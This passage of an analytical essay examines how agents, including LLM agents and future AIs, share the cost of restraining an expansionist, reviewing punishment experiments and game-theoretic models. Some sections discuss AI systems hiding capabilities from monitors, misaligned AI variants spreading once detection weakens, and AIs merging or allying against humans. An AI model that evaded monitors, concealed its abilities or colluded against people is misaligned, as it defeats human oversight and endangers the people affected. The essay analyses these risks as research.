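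Later studies suggest that reasoning models are not always worse at cooperating. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), ten agents fished from a shared lake for up to 50 rounds. They could punish one another at their own expense, and they voted on a common rule. A run ended when the fish ran out or the first agent starved. When fish stocks recovered quickly, runs with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer than those with any of the six other models, often nearly 50 rounds. Runs with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30.

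Differences between developers can be just as large. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in a similar game with 20 tokens a round. Without punishment or messages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o gave about 10 tokens, Grok 3 gave 1.5 and Qwen Plus gave none. All the models in these studies are well behind the best models of late 2026, so it is unclear how the newer ones would play.

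The lake study adds little about which agents punish. Gupta and colleagues measured how long the groups lasted and how efficiently they fished. They switched punishment off only in a simulation with simple rule-following agents, where cooperation then collapsed faster. In that simulation, the researchers set how often each type of agent punished. In the text, they describe selfish agents as punishing less, like second-order free-riders. But in their list of settings, selfish agents punish 40% to 50% of the violations they find, altruistic agents punish at most 10%, and neither type loses anything by punishing.

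By round 40, DeepSeek-R1 agents had proposed that each villager contribute to a common pool according to ability. But the pool was meant to keep poor villagers alive, not to fund enforcement.

### When punishment lowers contributions

In the human experiments, allowing punishment usually raised contributions. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave the same option to agents running on Qwen 2.5 models. In each of ten rounds, four agents received 20 tokens each, and every token an agent put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four. An agent could then spend one token to take three from another.

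The option to punish raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens among people, but lowered them among the agents at every model size. The table gives model sizes in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model size | Final contribution without punishment | Change when punishment is allowed | Extra punishment received per extra token given |
|---|---|---|---|
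| 0.5 | 9.78 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

At three of the six sizes, agents that gave more also received more punishment. Some people punish generous players too, often in revenge for being punished themselves. Revenge does not seem to explain the agents' behaviour, because the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with what it handed out in the next. However, agents did not know who had punished them, so the result is weak evidence about whether an agent would strike back at a known punisher.

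Teo treats the punishment of high contributors as a secondary finding that needs replication, because it changes direction with model size and shifts with the prompt's wording. The program that read the agents' answers counted any unreadable ones as zero punishment, so the agents may have punished more than was recorded.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) used almost the same game with a wider range of models. Allowing punishment significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models where a comparison was possible, in one case by more than half of the 20 points. The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest falls in contributions. It is unclear from this correlation alone whether punishment discouraged contributions or falling contributions provoked punishment.

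Many of these agents had little free-riding to punish. When punishment wasn't an option, eight of eleven models ended the game giving at least 78% of their points, whereas people typically end at about 15%. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never punished anyone, but they may have seen no free-riding to punish, since without that option Qwen3-8B agents always gave everything and Qwen3-14B agents always gave half.

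The agents' behaviour also depends on details that should not matter. In a separate two-player game, Bin Tareaf found that reversing the order in which the two actions were listed lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. An experiment with one model and one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a general disposition to enforce.

### A manager and a market

Seyedin and colleagues also tested what happens when only one agent can punish. Groups of five played 20 rounds, and a manager could spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment and another 10 on rewards, all from its own earnings. Each token in the pot returned 0.32 tokens to every member, so a manager recovered a token spent on punishment if the punishment raised later contributions by just over three tokens in total.

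With a manager, the share of cases in which Grok agents gave anything rose from 16% to 100%, and for Qwen agents it rose from zero to between 56% and 76%. Much of this increase may be due to communication, because the groups with a manager could exchange messages and the comparison groups could not. In another part of the study, messages alone raised the share to about 95% for Grok and as much as 62% for Qwen.

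Comparing groups that mixed different models is cleaner, because the agents could talk in all of them. Removing the manager lowered the cooperation rate by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix with Qwen, but by only half a point in the one mix without it. This suggests that a manager's powers matter most when a group includes a persistent free-rider. Each setup had only about five runs, and the results are reported without margins of error.

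Grok seldom contributed as an ordinary player but did well as manager, where it used punishment and sent few messages. GPT-4o almost always contributed but rarely used its powers as manager. As with the students Weber and colleagues studied, how often a model contributes may not predict well whether it will enforce.

Only the manager could punish, so no other agent could be blamed for leaving the job to it. Second-order free-riding was possible in a simulated market that Ng and Shen (2026) ran for 200 rounds in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 traded goods, and each could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. From round 51, they also added programs that always cheated, eventually 16 of them.

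In one of eight versions, agents could spend one unit to take three from a cheat. Honest agents earned an average of 685 units in that version, the lowest of the eight, compared with 1,209 when they could only exchange messages. They earned the most, 1,556, when a free mediator could carry out trades for them, which made cheating impossible.

Ng and Shen attribute the poor result to second-order free-riding. But if every agent had left punishment to the others, the market should have earned about as much as the one with messages alone. It earned 41% less in the first 50 rounds, before any of the cheating programs arrived. Too much punishment would explain this better than too little, though the difference could also be chance, because each version was run only once. Settling the matter would require a count of how often each agent punished.

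### Nobody has tested unequal stakes

No experiment appears to have given language-model agents different amounts to lose if nobody enforces. In the study by Seyedin and colleagues, the manager had more power than the others but received the same share of the pot. In *Outraged AI* (2025), the punisher has no stake. It watches one player treat another unfairly and can pay to punish the offender, at ten costs over 60 trials. The paper reports that models prioritize emotion over cost. This may be evidence about outrage, but not about how agents protect their own holdings.

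*Coopshift* (2026) gives language models a three-player volunteer's dilemma with equal stakes, in which the cost of volunteering ranges from 12.5% to 87.5% of the benefit. Each player should volunteer about 65% of the time at the lowest cost and 6% at the highest, according to the formula given earlier for equal players.

In *Internal vs. External* (2026), an overseer removes the poorest player every ten rounds. Spending tokens on punishment can put the punisher at risk of removal, but it can also save the punisher by making someone else the poorest. Punishment in this game may therefore have nothing to do with enforcing a rule.

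Some reinforcement-learning studies do not examine who bears the burden of punishing. *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026) automatically fines each defector in proportion to the number of cooperators nearby, and the cooperators give up nothing. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) focuses on how agents learn what the group disapproves of by seeing whom others "zap", rather than on who takes up punishing. The first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards also carries a penalty of 10 points. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) does discuss second-order free-riders, and notes that punishing them may simply create third-order ones.

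### An experiment that would test the argument

These agents play short games for points, and nobody has shown that they have satiable goals. Some prompts even give them open-ended goals. Ng and Shen tell each agent that its only goal is to maximise its own utility, and Seyedin and colleagues tell theirs to maximise their total earnings. The results are therefore evidence about how readily particular models punish, but they do not test whether satiable agents would free-ride on others' efforts to restrain an expansionist.

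A suitable experiment could use nine agents with 20 tokens each and a program that steals from all of them unless one of them pays 6 tokens to stop it. Researchers would vary how many tokens each agent needs and how many the program takes.

| Version | Tokens each agent needs | Tokens the program takes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus | One needs 20, eight need 13 | 8 from each | The eight pay, and the largest stakeholder can wait |
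| No surplus | All need 20 | 8 from one, 2 from each of the others | The largest stakeholder pays |
| Open-ended | Every token counts | 8 from each | Each may wait, with a 28% chance that anyone pays |

In the surplus version, the theft would leave every agent with 12 tokens. The agent that needs 20 has the most at stake because it would fall 8 short, but paying would leave it 6 short. Each of the other eight needs 13, so the theft would leave it 1 short, but it could pay 6 tokens and still have enough. Those eight therefore have a reason to pay and nothing to gain by waiting. If they wait anyway, they may value surplus tokens, in which case they are not satiable in the sense the argument requires.

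The second version tests step 5 directly. Only one agent loses more from the theft than it would spend on stopping it, so this agent should stop the theft every time. The third version repeats the earlier volunteer's dilemma among nine equal agents. The ratio of cost to stake is the same, so the figure is again 28%.

Telling a model that it needs only 13 tokens does not guarantee that it will act accordingly. The researchers could check by offering each agent a gamble that risks a token it needs for a chance to win ten it does not need. A satiable agent would refuse. Training agents on a capped reward instead of relying on a prompt would also help, although *Satisfied, Not Solving* found that a cap alone does not make agents behave as intended.

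Further versions could hide the agents' needs from one another, let the program grow stronger with each theft, or keep the same agent in the most exposed position for many rounds. Each version would need several models, many runs and more than one wording. Above all, the researchers should record which agent contributed each time, because average contributions don't show who made them.

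## Ways of sharing the cost

Step 5 of the argument assumes that satisfied agents cannot bind one another to share the burden of restraining an expansionist. People often do this through pledges, levies, rewards and appointed enforcers. But someone has to set up and maintain these arrangements, and an agent can leave that work to others too.

### Pledges that depend on other pledges

A conditional pledge commits an agent to contribute only if enough others do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that a conditional commitment can overcome the prisoner's dilemma, but an unconditional one cannot. In that dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does. One example of a conditional pledge is a plan for American states to give all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have promised the same.

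In the equal version of the nine-agent example, each agent holds 10 units and has 4 at stake, and restraint takes 12. The table compares plans that need different numbers of pledges and close once they have them.

| Pledges needed | Each pledger pays | Pledger has left | Non-pledger has left | Refusals that still leave enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.33 | 8.67 | – | 0 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 10 | 1 |
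| 6 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 5 |

If the plan needs all nine pledges, a single refusal stops it. An agent ends up with 8.67 units if it pledges and 6 if it refuses, so a self-interested agent pledges. It also risks nothing by pledging first, because it contributes only if the plan goes ahead.

However, a single refusal blocks this plan. An agent that refuses gives up only 2.67 units, so an expansionist that stands to gain 36 could bribe one and still keep most of its gain. An agent might also hold out for better terms. Once eight have pledged, the ninth can demand that they cover its share, and the eight would rather contribute 1.5 units each than lose 4 each.

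A plan that needs pledges from only six of the nine agents is harder to block, but every agent would rather be one of the three that don't contribute. McEvoy studied this problem in *Not It* with groups of ten students, who each had a minute to decide whether to join a coalition that would pay for a shared benefit. They saw one another's decisions as they were made, and joiners paid nothing unless enough people joined. In theory, the first students to decide should refuse, because the rest will then have to join to get any benefit.

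When the coalition needed only three joiners, it formed in 96% of trials, and most of the early deciders joined. When it needed six, it formed in 62% of trials, and at least half of the students in each of the first four positions refused. The cause of the difference is unclear because McEvoy also raised the cost of joining. With exactly six joiners, each joiner gained about 29 US cents and each refuser gained $1.80. Some students may have given up their 29 cents out of spite, to stop others from free-riding.

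Naming the contributors in advance stops agents from competing to be the first to refuse. *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, 1983) found that groups that could talk decided exactly how many people would contribute and who they would be, and always succeeded. Groups that could not talk failed 35% of the time, and when they succeeded, they made more contributions than necessary slightly over half the time. The paper suggests that naming works because each contributor knows the plan will fail without them. The nine agents could choose six contributors by lot, so that each agent would contribute 1.33 units on average.

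But an agent can avoid the lottery by staying away. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that free-riding can return when agents decide whether to take part, even if an agreement takes no resources to enforce. For example, suppose the agents who turn up do whatever is best for those present. Any four of the nine would stop the expansionist, since together they have 16 units at stake. An agent that expects the other eight to turn up therefore does best to stay away. If all nine reason alike and choose at random, each turns up about 22% of the time, and there is only an 11% chance that at least four do.

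Requiring all nine to take part would solve this only if the eight who joined would really let the plan fail because the ninth stayed out. Dixit and Olson also found an efficient equilibrium in their model, but even very small transaction costs can undo it.

*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (Hong and Lim, 2016) reports a laboratory test in which groups fell short of full efficiency but did better than Dixit and Olson predicted, particularly with more players. Talking beforehand did little to help. Talk may be most useful when a group uses it to settle who will pay, as in the 1983 experiments.

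Agents with unequal stakes can make more flexible pledges. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each country pass a law stating how much it will do for each level of effort by others. The countries then carry out the largest set of actions that meets all the conditions. For example, country A might offer to cut one gigatonne of carbon for every two cut worldwide, up to 10 gigatonnes. Three other countries might each offer to cut 8 if the worldwide total reaches 30. All four offers then take effect, and the total is 34.

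In the unequal version of the nine-agent example, the large holder could offer to contribute 8 units if each of the eight small holders contributes half a unit. Each small holder would then give up half a unit to save 2. But the small holders know that the large holder would rather contribute all 12 units than let the theft happen, so its offer works only if it has bound itself not to contribute when they refuse.

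Heitzig and colleagues assumed in their simulations that every country keeps its word. They say that if the laws turned out not to be binding enough, countries might need monitoring and additional sanctions, as with any treaty. Someone would then have to pay to enforce the pledges.

### A fund with a levy

A group can also pay for enforcement through a common fund. In Yamagishi's 1986 experiment, people playing a public goods game could contribute to a fund for sanctions. The sanctions fell on whoever gave least to the public good, so people could give nothing to the fund without being sanctioned for it. Yamagishi later replicated the main findings with 48 groups of four in North America. The Americans trusted others more than the Japanese participants in the earlier experiment had, and cooperated more when there were no sanctions. But the two nationalities did not differ as predicted in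 how much they gave to the fund.

In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) tested a punishment fund that also punishes people who don't pay into it. In each round, members of a group of five could put €0.50 into a shared pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1 and split equally among the participants. Before learning who had contributed, each could also pay €0.50 into a "police" fund. Anyone who took part but put nothing in the pot then lost €1 for every player who had paid for the police. From the eleventh round, players who had contributed to the pot but not to the police faced the same fine.

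In the six groups that had only the police fund, players rarely paid for it until this change. Afterwards, a majority paid in 83% of the last ten rounds, and contributions to the pot also rose. In eight other groups, players could also punish one another directly. There, a majority paid for the police in 88% of the last ten rounds, and direct punishment almost disappeared.

Fining non-payers solved the second-order problem, but average earnings fell by about a third in the groups with only a police fund, because players had to keep paying even when there was nobody to punish. No one could safely stop alone, since a player whose four partners all paid would lose €4 by refusing to pay 50 cents. Yet all five would have earned more by contributing to the pot and doing without police.

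The researchers also introduced the extra fine, so the players did not have to create it. Traulsen and colleagues could have made the fund cheaper, but they wanted to test whether players would choose a stable arrangement over a more profitable one. A better-designed fund might therefore waste less.

Starting such a fund may be the hardest part. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, argue that a fund should first punish people who don't pay into it, because it will then be more likely to have enough resources to punish anyone else. Rewards may also help. In a model by Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment*, a fund that rewards cooperation, including payments towards punishment, lets a punishment fund emerge in a large population of free-riders, and the rewards eventually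 disappear.

A levy could work well for satiable agents. In the unequal version, a levy of 13.3% on every holding raises the 12 units needed. The large holder contributes 6.7 units and each small holder contributes 0.67. If all nine are threshold agents that need 4 units each, every contribution comes out of surplus. The small holders' surplus alone would not cover the 12 units. The group also doesn't need to know anyone's satiation point, which an agent could misstate.

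Fines may not persuade the large holder to pay, because it would hardly notice losing a few units. For the same reason, it might not resist if another agent came to collect the levy. Small holders with nothing to spare would be more likely to resist. The collector must then be strong enough to take 13% of their holdings by force, and a collector that strong might also be able to take 40%.

### Spoils, fees and reputation

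Enforcement is less burdensome if the enforcer gets something that the others don't. Suppose that stopping the expansionist takes 3 units, as in the volunteer's dilemma, and that whoever stops it may take its 10 units. The enforcer ends up with 17 units and everyone else keeps 10. Agents that want more will then race to act instead of waiting.

Spoils appeal most to agents with open-ended goals. These agents are also the most likely to become the next expansionist, and each success makes them stronger. An enforcer might also accuse a harmless neighbour to seize its holdings.

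Letting an enforcer keep the spoils can also encourage it to delay. If the expansionist takes 0.1 units a day from each of the nine agents, an enforcer that waits a day loses 0.1 units, but the spoils grow by 0.9. Returning stolen units to their owners and giving the enforcer a fixed reward would remove this incentive.

However, someone has to pay the fee, and each agent would again prefer that others pay it. They may be especially reluctant to pay once the expansionist is gone. The United States did collect most of what its allies had promised for the Gulf War, but several of them still depended on its protection. Conditional pledges made in advance could fund a fee if the agents can enforce them.

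Reputation avoids this problem because people may reward an enforcer for selfish reasons. Someone who has punished a free-rider may seem more reliable as a partner, or more dangerous to cheat. *Reputational benefits for altruistic punishment* (Barclay, 2006) tested this in four studies with Canadian students.

In one study, 27 students played five rounds of a public goods game with three computer players that they thought were real people. One was a free-rider, and the other two contributed equally, but only one of them punished the free-rider. Each student then decided how much money to entrust to each player, knowing that it would triple and that the recipient could return any amount. On average, the students entrusted more to the punisher than to the non-punisher. Sixteen entrusted the same amount to both, nine entrusted more to the punisher, and two entrusted more to the non-punisher.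 An earlier study with only one round found no difference, perhaps because its participants had not seen the free-rider repeat the offence or respond to punishment.

Barclay then had 60 students play with one another. Those who punished the lowest contributor received more trust, while those who punished others without good reason received less. The extra trust seemed to make up for the cost of justified punishment, since the students who punished justifiably did not earn significantly less than the rest of their group. But about a fifth of all punishments were retaliation for earlier ones, a risk that anonymous games leave out.

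The students didn't return more money to punishers, and no one was clearly punished for failing to punish. So reputation gave people a reason to enforce, but no clear reason to fear leaving enforcement to others. Turkana listeners, by contrast, disapproved of a warrior who let a coward go unpunished.

A good reputation does little for a threshold agent that has all it needs and no use for partners. It helps a security seeker more, because others may hesitate to rob an agent known to punish. But these students typically spent only a few lab dollars on punishment, and ten lab dollars were worth one Canadian dollar, so the results don't show that reputation would make up for giving up most of an agent's holdings.

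### Appointing one enforcer

Appointing a single enforcer in advance keeps agents from waiting for one another to act or duplicating effort. *Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games* reports an experiment in which letting only one person punish raised cooperation as much as letting everyone punish, and earned the group more.

Other agents can share the enforcer's burden. *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game* (Ozono, Jin and colleagues, 2016) presents a system in which followers can give money to a leader, who can use it to punish any follower, including those who contribute to the public good but not to enforcement.

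This power could also make the leader dangerous, because an enforcer strong enough to stop an expansionist can probably rob a satisfied agent too. The others could fund it a little at a time and stop paying if it misbehaves, but this won't protect them once it can take what it wants. They could limit its powers, for example by letting it cut off an agent's computing power but not keep that agent's resources. They could also require several agents to approve each action, though an expansionist might bribe them to refuse. Rotating the job would share the burden and keep any one agent from building up too much strength, but some agents might be bad at enforcement.

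The safest enforcer may be one whose own goal is satiable. Suppose it needs 8 units in each period, can earn 5 by itself and receives 3 from the others as long as it does its job. It would gain nothing by stealing more, and it would risk losing the 3 units if it tried. An enforcer with an open-ended goal would weigh those 3 units against everything it could take. The others may be unable to tell which kind they have chosen. Rhodes and Pergamum could not tell when they turned to Rome. If the enforcer's goal turns out to be open-ended, the others will have to restrain it, and each will again want to leave that to the rest. They should therefore keep the enforcer weak enough for a few of them to defeat.

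### What AI agents could do that people cannot

AI agents might avoid some of these problems by merging. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, used two companies as an analogy for two AIs that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and may miss opportunities because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of this, but makes it harder to ensure that everyone in the company acts in its owners' interests. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to two AIs, which could create a new AI to serve them both.

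Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), arguing that AIs could probably coordinate much more easily than people, and on a larger scale. One way to do this is to merge their utility functions.

If the nine equal agents merged, the new agent would hold all 90 units and have all 36 at stake, so it would spend 12 on restraint. It would be satiable as long as all of its members were. If each needed 8 units, for example, the merged agent would need 72. But a single member with an open-ended goal would make the merged agent's goals open-ended too, and the merged agent would control the resources of all nine.

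Merging does not remove the incentive to stay out. If eight of nine agents merged, they would still gain by restraining the expansionist, and the ninth would benefit without contributing. Dai points out that an AI that lets people shut it down may be unable to merge with one that does not, so agents under human control might be left out. A coalition of AI agents able to restrain another AI could also act against people, even if its members' goals conflict, as *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues.

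Agents that stay separate could instead read one another's code. In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) analysed games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before acting. In the nine-agent example, each agent could submit a program that contributes 1.33 units if the other eight programs are exact copies of it, and nothing otherwise. If an agent changed its program to avoid contributing, the plan would fail and that agent would have 6 units instead of 8.67. The agents then need no court to enforce their pledges. Heitzig and colleagues note that their conditional commitments can be seen as a special case of this idea.

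Tennenholtz proved that such programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In the nine-agent example, this includes every division of the 12 units in which no agent contributes more than 4. Six agents could contribute nothing while the other three contribute 4 each and gain nothing. Readable code can therefore enforce an agreement, but it does not determine which one the agents reach.

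Requiring exact copies is also fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that two slightly different versions of the program will refuse to cooperate with each other. A program could instead look for a proof that the others will cooperate, but finding one may be difficult or impossible if the others are large neural networks.

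*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a more practical method for two players. The program usually simulates the other player and copies what it does, but with a small probability it cooperates without running the simulation. This keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

This simulation method does not extend easily to larger groups. If each of nine programs tried to simulate the other eight, every simulation could start eight more. The process would be certain to end only if each program had at least a 7/8 chance of acting without simulating the others.

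An enforcer that simulates only one other player may not know whom to punish. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, one player can punish either of two others. If it simulates one of them and sees that player cheat, it cannot tell whether the player cheated first or was retaliating against the third. In the researchers' solution, all programs use the same random numbers to limit how many steps of simulation they run. Each program can then simulate all the others without running forever, and together they can support almost every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

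Agents may not understand one another well enough to do any of this. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023) objects that AIs may have no explicit utility functions to merge, and compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. In the discussion, Dai replied that AIs could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between theirs. They would then need to check that the successor had those values. Dai also expects AIs with simple values to find coordination easier. This could help both an agent that wants only to maintain one bridge and one that wants as many bridges as possible.

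Language models can already write programs for games of this kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, found that some of the models' strategies were cooperative, while others maximised their own payoff or were deceptive. An agent that can read another's program may still fail to recognise the intent behind it.

Perfectly readable code could even make free-riding easier. Suppose one agent publishes an unchangeable program that never contributes. If the other eight have not yet committed themselves, they do better by contributing 1.5 units each than by giving up, so the first agent keeps all 10 of its units. The eight could prevent this by first committing to contribute only if all nine do, but then nobody would contribute if a single agent had already committed to refusing. Every agent therefore has a reason to commit before the others. If six simultaneously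 commit to contributing nothing, the other three gain nothing by contributing, and the expansionist takes its 36 units.

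## Whether those who pay fall behind

Any way of sharing the burden of restraint works only as long as the agents that contribute remain strong enough to keep contributing. Suppose an agent's holdings grow by 5% a period, or by 3% if it helps restrain the expansionist. If a contributor and a non-contributor start out equal, the non-contributor has almost twice as much after 35 periods and nearly seven times as much after 100.

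A satiable agent may not mind being smaller than others, as long as it has enough for its goals. But its power to restrain them depends on its relative size. Suppose a satiable agent and an expansionist start at the same size, the satiable agent grows by 3% a period and the expansionist by 5%, and stopping the expansionist always takes resources equal to 30% of the expansionist's holdings. At first, that is also 30% of the satiable agent's holdings. It rises to 59% after 35 periods, and after 63 the satiable agent can no longer stop the expansionist alone.

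Satiability may slow an agent's growth even more than paying for restraint does. A threshold agent has no direct use for growth beyond its satiation point, so it might stop investing. If it and the expansionist start at the same size, and only the expansionist grows, by 5% a period, it will be less than a fifth of the expansionist's size after 35 periods, even if it never spends anything on restraint. The locust-like agents that Carlsmith describes, which value growth itself, would never stop investing. A satiable agent therefore has to keep growing past its satiation point to remain able to restrain them.

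Most public goods experiments give players a fresh endowment every round, which hides whether those who pay fall behind. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) instead had groups of four play 20 rounds in which each player's earnings from one round became the endowment for the next. Punishing someone therefore left both the punisher and the punished player with less to contribute later. Only a few groups achieved long-term cooperation. This result is about whole groups, though, and those who pay can fall behind even in a group that succeeds.

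### The most caring give first

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models several AIs that all care about people to some degree. Each can give people some of its output, and such gifts are a public good among the AIs. An AI puts weight α on people's welfare and 1 − α on its own goal, and it keeps giving while

α × u′(X) > (1 − α) × κ

where X is the share of output that people receive from all the AIs together, u′(X) is what people gain from slightly more, and κ is what an AI's own goal loses per unit given away.

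X and κ are the same for every AI, so the AIs differ only in α, how much they care. If giving is worthwhile for one AI, it is even more worthwhile for an AI that cares more, which would keep giving until it had nothing left. An AI therefore gives only after every AI that cares more has given all it has. Mohseni takes this result from Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's work on the private provision of public goods.

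"All it has" means an AI's output for that period. An AI that gives all its output keeps its existing resources but adds nothing to them, while AIs that give less continue to grow. For example, suppose two AIs hold 10 units each and together produce 1 unit a period, in proportion to their holdings. If one gives away all its output and the other keeps everything, the giver's share of their combined holdings falls from a half to a third in about 17 periods, and to a quarter in about 31. The giver therefore produces a shrinking share of what people could receive.

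Mohseni proves that one AI that cares too little is enough to cause this decline. However much the other AIs care, people's share of output eventually falls so low that they are no better off than before AI.

If restraint works the same way, the agent with the most at stake contributes first and falls behind. The burden then spreads to agents with less at stake, which want less restraint. Threshold agents fit this model only partly, because several of them might contribute from their surplus at the same time. But an agent can't invest a surplus it has given away, so contributing can leave it weaker even when it gives up nothing it values.

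### When those who keep more spread

Mohseni also considers competing variants of an AI that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a fraction x of their resources to people, and misaligned variants leave nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources, so the expected sanction is σq. Misaligned variants spread if

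σq < x

In other words, they spread unless the expected sanction is at least as large as what the aligned variants give up.

This assumes that the monitors come from outside the population. If they come from within it, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread among the monitors. Let z be the misaligned share of the population, and let q now be the detection rate when every monitor is aligned. The actual rate is then q(1 − z), and there is a tipping point at

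z = 1 − x/(σq)

Suppose x = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and q = 0.4. While misaligned variants are rare, their expected sanction is 0.2, twice what aligned variants give up. The tipping point is a misaligned share of 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. At a share of 40%, the expected sanction is 0.12 and the misaligned variants die out, but at 60% it falls to 0.08 and they take over.

Slightly worse detection makes the population much more fragile. With q = 0.25, the tipping point falls to 20%, and with q = 0.2 or less, no level is safe. Mohseni expects detection to get worse as AI becomes more capable, partly because capable AIs have reason to hide what they can do.

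Mohseni models care for people, not restraint of an expansionist, and assumes that the sanctions are already in place. Monitors in the model give up nothing to do their work. Applying the result to agents that give something up to restrain an expansionist is therefore an inference, and the model would need to include what monitors give up.

Suppose monitoring takes a further 0.02 of an agent's resources. An aligned agent that monitors keeps 0.88, while one that leaves monitoring to others keeps 0.90. These second-order free-riders spread because nobody sanctions them. Once fewer than half of all agents monitor, the expected sanction falls below 0.1, and agents that give nothing begin to spread too. Sanctioning the agents that don't monitor could prevent this, but someone would have to detect them.

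### When offenders are rare

Evolutionary models suggest that the gap between those who punish and those who don't may be too small to matter. In *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) set out to explain why people punish even when they lose by it, including in one-off encounters. A contributor to a public good gives something up every time, but a punisher does so only when there is someone to punish. Once punishers are common, few people need punishing, as in Oliver's argument, so punishers do almost as well as everyone else. Groups with punishers then need only a modest advantage over other groups for punishment to survive.

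The gap depends heavily on how often an agent has to pay. The table shows how large a non-payer becomes relative to a payer if both start at the same size and would grow by 5% a period without the expense.

| What the payer gives up | Non-payer's relative size after 35 periods | After 100 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points of growth, every period | 1.96 | 6.8 |
| 2 percentage points of growth, one period in 50 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
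| 1 percentage point of growth, every period | 1.40 | 2.6 |
| 24% of its holdings, once | 1.32 | 1.32 |

The second row shows the effect of rare offences. In the last row, the large holder uses 12 of its 50 units to disable an expansionist permanently. The holder stays behind, but the gap never widens.

*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) describes punishers who do not fall behind on average. In its main example, people interact in groups of 18. Those willing to punish first signal this, which lowers their own payoff, and they punish only if enough others have signalled too. Each punisher loses less when more take part, so when four punish together, each loses a sixteenth of what a lone punisher would.

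An agent does better as a punisher than as a non-punisher only when its group has just enough punishers to sustain cooperation. If there are more, it could leave the punishing to the others, and if there are fewer, its signal is wasted. The population can settle at a mix where these gains and losses cancel out, so that punishers and non-punishers earn the same.

That equality is an average over many groups. A satisfied agent that stays in one group with more enforcers than necessary will still fall behind. Punishers may also die out if they start out too rare. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) allows every possible strategy, including punishing contributors, and finds that coordinated punishment can emerge but that antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limits its stability.

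Long laboratory games partly support the claim that punishment becomes less necessary over time. Engelmann and Nikiforakis describe a 2008 finding by Gächter and colleagues that groups able to punish often earn less at first, but earn more as cooperation rises and less punishment is needed. In Live Science's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, Gächter says that punishment eventually "just works as a threat". *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* also reports earnings that started low and rose over time.

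These earnings are for whole groups, and a group's earnings can rise while its punishers fall behind. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues compared individuals in repeated two-person games and found that non-punishers earned more. *When Punishment Pays* (2013) argues that this result has little bearing on larger groups. In a pair, a player can respond to cheating by refusing to cooperate, so separate punishment is unnecessary, but in a larger group, refusing to contribute also hurts members who did nothing wrong.

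### An expansionist that needs constant watching

A lone expansionist may behave well only because others are watching it. If so, the agents restraining it must keep giving up growth even when there is nothing to punish. If one agent gives up one percentage point of growth to keep watch, the others are 40% larger than it after 35 periods, as in the third row of the table, even if the expansionist has taken nothing in that time.

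*Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2026) models people who can help one another and have public reputations. One strategy in the model is to help those with a good reputation and punish those with a bad one. If this strategy carries even a small constant cost, such as the effort of keeping track of reputations, people who help everyone and never punish displace those who use it.

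A more elaborate strategy, which also passes on help received from others, can survive a modest fixed disadvantage, but only while some defectors remain. People who help everyone also help defectors, which gives them a bad reputation and makes them targets for punishment. Without defectors, those who help everyone would be indistinguishable from punishers. A permanent expansionist might help preserve enforcement in the same way, if satisfied agents punished anyone who did business with it.

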